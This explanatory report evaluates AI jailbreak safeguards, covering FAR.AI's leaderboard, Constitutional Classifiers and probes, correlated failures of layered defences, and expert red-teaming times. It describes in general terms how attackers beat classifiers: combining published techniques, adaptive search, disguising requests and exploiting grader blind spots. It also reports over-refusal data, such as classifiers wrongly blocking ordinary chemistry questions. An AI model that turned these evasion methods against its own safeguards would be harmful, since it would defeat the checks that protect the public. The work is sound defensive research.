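The measured success rate also depends on how many queries the evaluator allows. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the search eventually succeeded in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. An evaluator who had allowed only 13 would have reported a success rate of about 50%. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and the team suspected that several separate runs would work better than one longer run.

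Evaluators also need to decide in advance when to stop and how to confirm a success. Without such a rule, a team could give up after an afternoon and report that it had found no jailbreak, or it could stop at the first promising result, which may be luck. Suppose a team tries 1,000 jailbreaks on eight harmful requests each, and every jailbreak has a true success rate of 30%. By chance, about 11 of them would work on at least six of the eight requests and appear to have a success rate of 75% or more. Testing those 11 on new requests would show that nearly all of them are less effective than they first appeared.

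The grader needs more care than in a fixed benchmark because the search keeps whatever scores highly. If the grader has a blind spot, the search tends to find it and produce more and more answers that exploit it. In the retest of StruQ, for example, the automated attacker got high scores from a trick that revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

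### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit AI research organisation in Berkeley, used automated search to compare the safeguards of four leading commercial models. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes a method between a fixed benchmark and an adaptive attack. The software builds a huge variety of new attacks but doesn't revise them in response to what the model does. FAR.AI left out methods that make such revisions because running them on so many attacks and requests would have cost too much.

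The researchers began with 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The software drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 basic types of attack. One experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from techniques that tend to work well, without tailoring them to any particular model.

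The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly. To save money, FAR.AI tested the combinations in three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers ran the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. This definition, which differs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's, required a jailbreak to work in only one of the five domains.

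| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

For xAI's Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. However, across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the success rates of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore showed where the safeguards were weakest, but greatly understated how weak they were.

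Biology was the exception to Grok's poor results. The expert had found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but neither method found any for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

Some biology jailbreaks may have gone undetected because the grader misses about a third of real successes in that domain. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The ten biology jailbreaks found for Grok 4.3 show that jailbreaks can still reach the threshold, perhaps because the strongest ones produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Even so, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the grader misses far fewer successes.

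Grader error is unlikely to explain the gap between models, since the same grader recorded hundreds of successes on Grok and Gemini. But its miss rate for well-defended models is unknown, because FAR.AI's staff ultimately found no real jailbreaks among the 200 answers they labelled from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Fable 5's result also reflects how much the system blocked. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's outer safeguards stopped all of them before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards stopped at least 80% of the biology and cyber requests but less than 3% of the chemical ones, and the model itself almost always refused the rest. The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't penalise a model for blocking legitimate work.

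### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the amount FAR.AI spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They include only the cost of using the models, so they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. An attacker without such software would have to build it or find another way.

The technical report also estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. It counts each near-identical jailbreak as less than one, because variations on the same trick are not separate weaknesses. It also assumes that the attacker tests each combination on eight requests and pays for a fuller test of about 100 only if the combination does well. The estimates for Grok 4.5 range from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyber. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),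 FAR.AI's announcement, uses the simpler average instead, which changes the order of the domains as well as the prices. It gives $24 for cyber and calls it Grok's weakest domain.

The ranking of the models by cost is more stable. When FAR.AI varied the main assumptions, Grok 4.5 always remained the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the attacker's strategy can change the cost by a factor of ten. Finding a cyber jailbreak for Gemini would cost an estimated $581 with the short preliminary test and $6,200 without it.

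FAR.AI reports that finding a jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,200. It gives the same figure wherever its random search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure is a statistical lower bound, so it cannot show which of the two stronger models is harder to jailbreak. It also applies to the average cost, and some attackers would spend less than average. If finding a jailbreak cost $14,200 on average and every try had the same chance of success, an attacker would have nearly a one in ten chance of finding one for $1,420.

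### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks, all fixed, that any leading model should withstand. Under version 1.0, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no listed technique, or easily discovered combination of them, reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

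The standard is useful mainly for identifying weak safeguards. According to FAR.AI, a developer can meet it with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly, so a model that fails has weaknesses its developer could have fixed. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support this argument, since both withstood every attack in the test. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many other techniques.

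*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. A shared test such as the Minimal Standard fills this gap. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require AI systems to meet the standard before buying them, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

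Requiring the standard would also give developers a reason to train specifically against the listed attacks, and a pass would then be less informative, as happened with older benchmarks. FAR.AI encourages developers to generate training data with its method, and plans to revise the list as attackers and developers find new methods.

The July results are several months old, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Google's newer model was still easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's November tests on chemical and biological weapons.

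### What "none found" means

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same unknown probability of success *p*, and all of them fail. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a tester would see 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time.

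For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work. The sample came from more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and the test cannot rule out that hundreds of thousands exist among combinations of these 67 techniques alone.

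The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. A thousand slight variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, so their failure is much weaker evidence than the failure of a thousand different ideas. Adaptive searches build each new prompt from earlier ones, so an evaluator who runs a single search with 800 queries can't count them as 800 attempts in the formula. Ten separate searches that all fail are closer to ten independent attempts, but the rule of three is too rough for so few. Solving the equation directly gives an upper bound of 26% for the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed.

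An even bigger limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks from the same source, and it can fail badly for a different attacker. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.8% for the success rate of random combinations. The expert, who used the same set of techniques but did not choose combinations at random, succeeded with 46%.

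More random tests would not solve this problem. Ten thousand failed attacks would lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.03% for random combinations, but would give no bound for an attacker who chooses combinations well or uses a technique that isn't on the list. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by using attackers with different skills and methods, so it matters that FAR.AI's expert also failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, 500 failures give an upper bound of 0.6% for combinations that this expert would choose in the same way. That bound doesn't apply to another expert, or to the same one after weeks of studying a single model.

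Adaptive attacks are the most important omission, because FAR.AI itself expects them to be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a study by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues that AISI announced in February 2026, reports that a fully automated attack defeated some of the strongest classifiers in use but set off many warnings in the process. Developers therefore need to look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges as well as checking each one separately.

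## Experiments that compare safeguards and combine layers

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares finished products, so it can't show how much each safeguard inside a product contributes. Researchers measure that by sending the same attacks to the same model with a safeguard on and then off. If nothing else changes, any difference too large to be chance comes from the safeguard. Anthropic has published several such comparisons for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' prompts and the model's answers.

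### Training classifiers from written rules

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A version of the model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers in every category. Software created more examples by translating and rewording these and adding the styles of known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without collecting data by hand.

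The researchers then fine-tuned language models on the examples. The output classifier has the harder task because it has to estimate from an unfinished answer how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. In one test, in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, it stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

The classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks when the researchers left out the examples generated from the rules about harmless content. Developers set the threshold to keep false refusals below a limit, so a classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold, which lets more attacks through.

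### The 2025 results with and without classifiers

In the main test, Sharma and colleagues sent 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals. Some prompts used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers had not simply memorised the attacks. But nobody adjusted the prompts in response to the classifiers, so the test, like any fixed benchmark, does not measure how well they hold up against attackers who adapt.

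The researchers measured false refusals on 5,000 real conversations. The rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, and the true change could be higher or lower. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The classifiers would have affected chemists much more than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked 3.4% of a sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% the model itself refused. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% of the questions on an easier chemistry test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

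The researchers also added the layers one at a time and replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. These figures probably understate the value of refusal training. The red-teamers had written the prompts to get past classifiers, often by rewording requests until they seemed harmless, and refusal training does little against such requests.

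### The prototype and the public challenge

In the study, red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The increase of 0.38 points comes from a later system with different classifiers and a different constitution. The study therefore doesn't show that one system achieved both results.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports achieved this for all ten. When the researchers required about as much detail as the model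 without safeguards would give, the most successful person got six answers, even after combining several jailbreaks.

Many of the best attempts exploited the grader. Long answers scored well because they covered many topics, and some rewordings drew out general information that matched the grader's checklist. The scores therefore probably overstate how much useful help the red-teamers obtained. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would not reveal such a bug.

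Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. They assume that an attacker completes each step of a project with a probability of 95% when given full detail and 50% when given half the detail. An attacker who gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise has an average success rate of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, per step. Compared with getting full detail on every step, this reduces the chance of completing a 50-step project from 7.7% to about 0.0002%, but the chance of completing a five-step project only from 77% to 27%. The model also assumes that attackers cannot retry a failed step, which real attackers often can, so the 50-step result is far too optimistic as a forecast of how well safeguards would work.

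In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

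The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, although on a live service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, the successful jailbreak showed that the failure of 183 skilled people to find one had been weak evidence that none existed for this type of safeguard.

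### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the design. Some attacks hid the request from the input classifier, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which couldn't see the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. That context can reveal, for example, that an odd list of ingredients answers a harmful request.

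The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, so the researchers built a cascade, in which a lightweight check screens every exchange and passes some on to a stronger classifier. The first version of the check used about a third as much compute as the stronger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on every exchange, and most of that went to the check. In the final system, a probe does the screening with almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the total to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of what the first version used. Anthropic puts the added compute of the final system at about 1% when it protects Claude Opus 4.

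Two independent blockers fail only if an attack gets past both, but a cascade fails if the attack gets past the first check, because the stronger classifier then never receives the exchange. If the first check forwards 98% of attacks and the stronger classifier stops 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. The first check therefore needs a low threshold, which produces many false alarms. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system would have refused fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe forwarded.

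Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
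| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker. Per query, red-teamers found about 3.7 times as many vulnerabilities in the oldest system as in the newest. If the two were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the newest system about 15% of the time. Queries from the same person are also not independent. Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between the tests, and the protected models differed too.

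The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final test also does not prove that none exists. Participants in the reward programme found none that drew fully detailed answers from the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to discover.

The size of the improvement in false refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals that the 2025 study measured on a small sample. In the newer study, the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

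### What probes add

A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training a probe to monitor an answer as it appears is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learns to flag those would also flag ordinary answers. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. The resulting probe let through about 1.4%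 of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts and did almost as well as the stronger classifier.

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe could catch some attacks that the classifier missed. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit. But weighting the probe and classifier equally worked nearly as well, so the exaggeration is probably small.

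Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activity. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a reason for doubt, because it shows that an automated attack can fool a probe. On one small, older open-weight model, a probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that the attack had optimised against it. On another model, a probe blocked 49% of such prompts. However, the attacker could check every candidate prompt against the probe, which an ordinary user of Claude cannot do, and the probes were simpler than Anthropic's.

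Each new model needs its own probe, so *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) examines whether developers can predict how well a probe will work. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using six datasets and between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it scores a random harmless example higher than a random harmful one, so an error of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

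With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the size of the model:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, and *A* and *α* are constants for each family of models and each task. With *D* labels, the expected error is

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *B* is another constant. In a test where probes judged whether statements were true, the Qwen2.5 family had *A* = 0.15, *α* = 0.22 and *B* = 3,400. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.14, of which 0.10 is the floor. Collecting more labels could therefore remove at most 0.04 of the error, and any further improvement would need a larger model or a different kind of probe. Each doubling of model size lowered the floor by 14% in this family and by 7% to 24% in the others.

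When Wu and Wei fitted these formulas to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the ranking error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This is useful for planning, and it is encouraging that probes work better on larger models. But ranking error is a poor guide to how a probe performs at the very low false alarm rates that a public service needs. Suppose 5% of harmless examples score higher than every harmful one, and the rest score lower. The ranking error is only 0.05, yet at any threshold that flags less than 5% of harmless examples, the probe catches no harmful ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise warns that ranking scores can greatly overstate a safeguard's usefulness under a strict limit on false alarms. Wu and Wei also didn't test the probes against attackers who adapt to them.

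### When layers fail together

If one layer misses a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of attacks and another misses *p*<sub>2</sub>, the share that gets past both is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. For the earlier example of two layers that each miss 10%, this simplifies to 1% + 9% × *ρ*, which ranges from 1% for independent failures to 10% for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.4, the layers miss 4.6% together, so a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the successful attacks by a factor of more than four.

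In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such correlations for safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two Anthropic models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

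This suggests that a different kind of check adds more than another language model does. Yang took each possible group of three judges and added either the rules or the remaining judge as a fourth layer. Over all four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the remaining judge caught 22. These counts treat an action sent to a human reviewer as missed. If such actions count as caught, the figures are 31 for the rules and 21 for the remaining judge. Judges from different companies failed together about as often as judges from the same company.

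Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that the groups of judges had missed. Even independent layers can miss many harmful actions. The original rules missed 53% of those in areas they hadn't been written for. Yang's test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but this doesn't establish that they were independent. None of the actions came from an attacker adapting to the safeguards, and such an attacker would look for cases that get past every layer.

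*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did use an adaptive attacker, against a seven-layer defence on small, older models. One layer, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection. The attacker succeeded 3% of the time against that layer alone and 2% against all seven. Without the classifier, the other six layers let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% that the researchers had predicted from testing each layer separately. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five reduced the attacker's success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18.

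The full system also refused more harmless requests than expected. The separate tests implied that it would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, but it refused 83%, including many that no single layer had refused. Some layers change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, so later layers receive different input than they did in the separate tests.

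Much of the overlap between layers arose because the model gave harmful answers to some requests much more readily than to others. This can make the layers' failures strongly correlated even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose two layers each miss 91% of attacks on the tenth of requests that the model answers most readily and 1% of attacks on the rest, and that they fail independently on any given request. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss 8.3%. Adding a third layer with the same miss rates would lower this only to about 7.5%. A developer would gain more from working on the requests the model answers most readily than from adding that layer.

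### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million exchanges, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

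In general, if *b* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In this example, catching every harmful exchange would barely change the share of alarms that are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 9%. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

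As with graders, a test set with many harmful examples hides this problem. If half the examples were harmful, 99.9% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

A cascade works well here because the first check passes on a group of exchanges in which a much larger share is harmful. Of the 10,095 exchanges flagged in the example, roughly one in 106 is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all exchanges. If a second check catches 95% of these harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Nearly half of the final alarms are correct, and the system still catches 90% of all harmful exchanges. The gain would be smaller if the second check tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

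The right response to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Blocking 10,000 harmless answers out of 10 million may be acceptable, but banning the people who asked for them would not be. Repeated alarms on one account are stronger evidence of misuse, because someone planning an attack usually needs many answers. But a chemist who triggers the classifier once by mistake will probably do so again. A developer therefore can't treat ten alarms from one person as independent evidence.

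### Thresholds and the safety margin

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals for the 2025 classifiers, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on ordinary multi-turn conversations and five points on a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

A developer can also start from the harm it wants to prevent. Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, *L* the cost of answering a harmful request and *c* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better on average when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means when

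*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If one harmful answer is as bad as 999 false refusals, the developer should refuse any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Of the requests exactly at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 are innocent. Anthropic follows this reasoning when it keeps a safety margin by blocking requests that are probably harmless.

A safety margin also makes disguises less effective. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous ones usually score about 90, and an attacker has a disguise that lowers the score by 45 points. The disguised request then scores about 45, so it gets through if the threshold is 50. A threshold of 20 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 20 and 50. Anthropic chose an especially wide margin for biology when it released Fable 5.

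This reasoning works only if the scores correspond to real probabilities. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* points out that developers who need very few false alarms depend on this, because otherwise a threshold won't produce the error rate they intended. The error rate also depends on what users ask. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* set one probe's threshold to block 1% of general instructions. With that probe, 26% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones went unanswered, compared with 8% without it.

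Developers can reduce false refusals without raising the threshold if they build a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After red-teamers tested the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers using the same constitution. These refused about 1.74% of real traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against them. But the red-teamers had developed those attacks against the prototype, so the comparison probably overstates how well the new classifiers would resist people attacking them directly.

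## Expert red-teaming, bounties and public contests

Developers and governments ask experts to break a system because replaying recorded attacks can't show how long a safeguard would last against skilled people working on it. They often report how many hours the experts needed to break it instead of a success rate.

### How an expert exercise runs

Testers start with a set of requests that the safeguards are supposed to block. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used requests about biology and cybersecurity, with separate grading rubrics, and asked four private red-teaming organisations to look for universal jailbreaks. An attack first had to draw forbidden answers to several requests. OpenAI then tried successful attacks on longer tests such as CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps. A jailbreak that gets one answer may still fail partway through such a long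 task.

The four organisations ran their attacks through a special version of the API that behaved like the finished product. Unlike real attackers, they could also see the classifiers' verdicts and read the safety monitor's reasoning, so they had a good idea of what had stopped a failed attempt.

Testing began on June 3, 2026, and lasted more than a month, while OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to what the testers found. OpenAI says it had mitigated all their findings by the July launch. Changing safeguards during testing is a good way to fix them, but it gives a poor measure of the final version, because the testers attacked a series of slightly different systems and may have had little time with the last.

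Red-teaming results depend on how success is defined as well as on the time allowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, counts a universal jailbreak as strong if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. An attack that made the model comply but give much less accurate answers would not qualify.

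The number of hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak is more informative than the percentage of attempts that succeed, because an attacker has to find one only once. An expert who fails 500 times and then finds one has a success rate of 0.2%, but can use that jailbreak on every later request until the developer fixes it.

Counting the hours spent red-teaming leaves out what the testers already knew, and OpenAI notes that its regular red-teamers build up knowledge from one model to the next. It also measures how long it takes to find a jailbreak, which is much longer than it takes to copy one.

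A single time is also a very rough measurement. Suppose a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. The probability that the search takes longer than *t* is then

*P*(*T* > *t*) = *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

where *m* is the average time over many such searches. If one search takes seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from about 2 hours to more than 270.

### AISI's results from 2024 to 2026

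By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, though the time this took varied widely. In one comparison, AISI's experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the later one.

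Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, also said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some companies' newest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours. He added that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
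| Two systems released six months apart, for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| New models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| Other harms and biological misuse, in one model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |

The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the 40-fold difference as an improvement "between model generations", which suggests steady progress over time. But AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that one company made both. Models of the same age can differ by a factor of ten, so part of the gap may reflect differences between companies.

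Chance could also have played a part. If two systems are equally hard to break and the search times follow the formula above, the probability that one search takes at least *k* times as long as the other is 2/(*k* + 1), or about 5% for *k* = 40. One search on each system is therefore barely enough to show that the later system was harder to break, and far too little to show that it was 40 times harder.

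The experts' methods for breaking the two systems are better evidence of progress. They broke the earlier one with a public vulnerability that a novice could have looked up, but had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to do the same. It cautions that this test measured whether the models complied, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

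Both AISI and Davies attribute the improvement mainly to spending on defences, such as separate classifiers and extra training. This would explain why protection is so uneven. A company may build a monitor for biology that does nothing about fraud, and it may give its best safeguards to only some of its products. Biological misuse may also be easier to block, because safeguards inconvenience fewer innocent users when a subject has fewer legitimate uses. Even for biological misuse, AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

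OpenAI later reported that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the company had provided, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harms other than biology, which suggests that at least one developer has extended serious protection to cybersecurity. The two times are only loosely comparable, because the models and requests were different.

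OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers. This result covers only attacks OpenAI already knew of, so a new attack could still succeed.

AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked for long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI had meanwhile used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. With the best jailbreak from these searches, the model completed 10% of CyberGym tasks despite the safeguards, compared with 83% when OpenAI turned off blocking. After further fixes, that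 jailbreak succeeded on none of the tasks. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for AISI's jailbreaks, but people evidently found serious weaknesses within hours that remained despite the automated searches.

OpenAI reports that its next model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages can't be converted into hours of red-teaming, and they may overstate the progress because OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to break earlier models. However, half of those prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

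AISI argues that imperfect safeguards are worth having because they delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so attackers will eventually be able to get a similar model without safeguards. Until then, governments and companies can prepare, and AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". A safeguard that an expert can break in seven hours can delay misuse by months only if few people have the skill, nobody publishes the method, and the developer soon finds and fixes the flaw.

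### Bounties and contests

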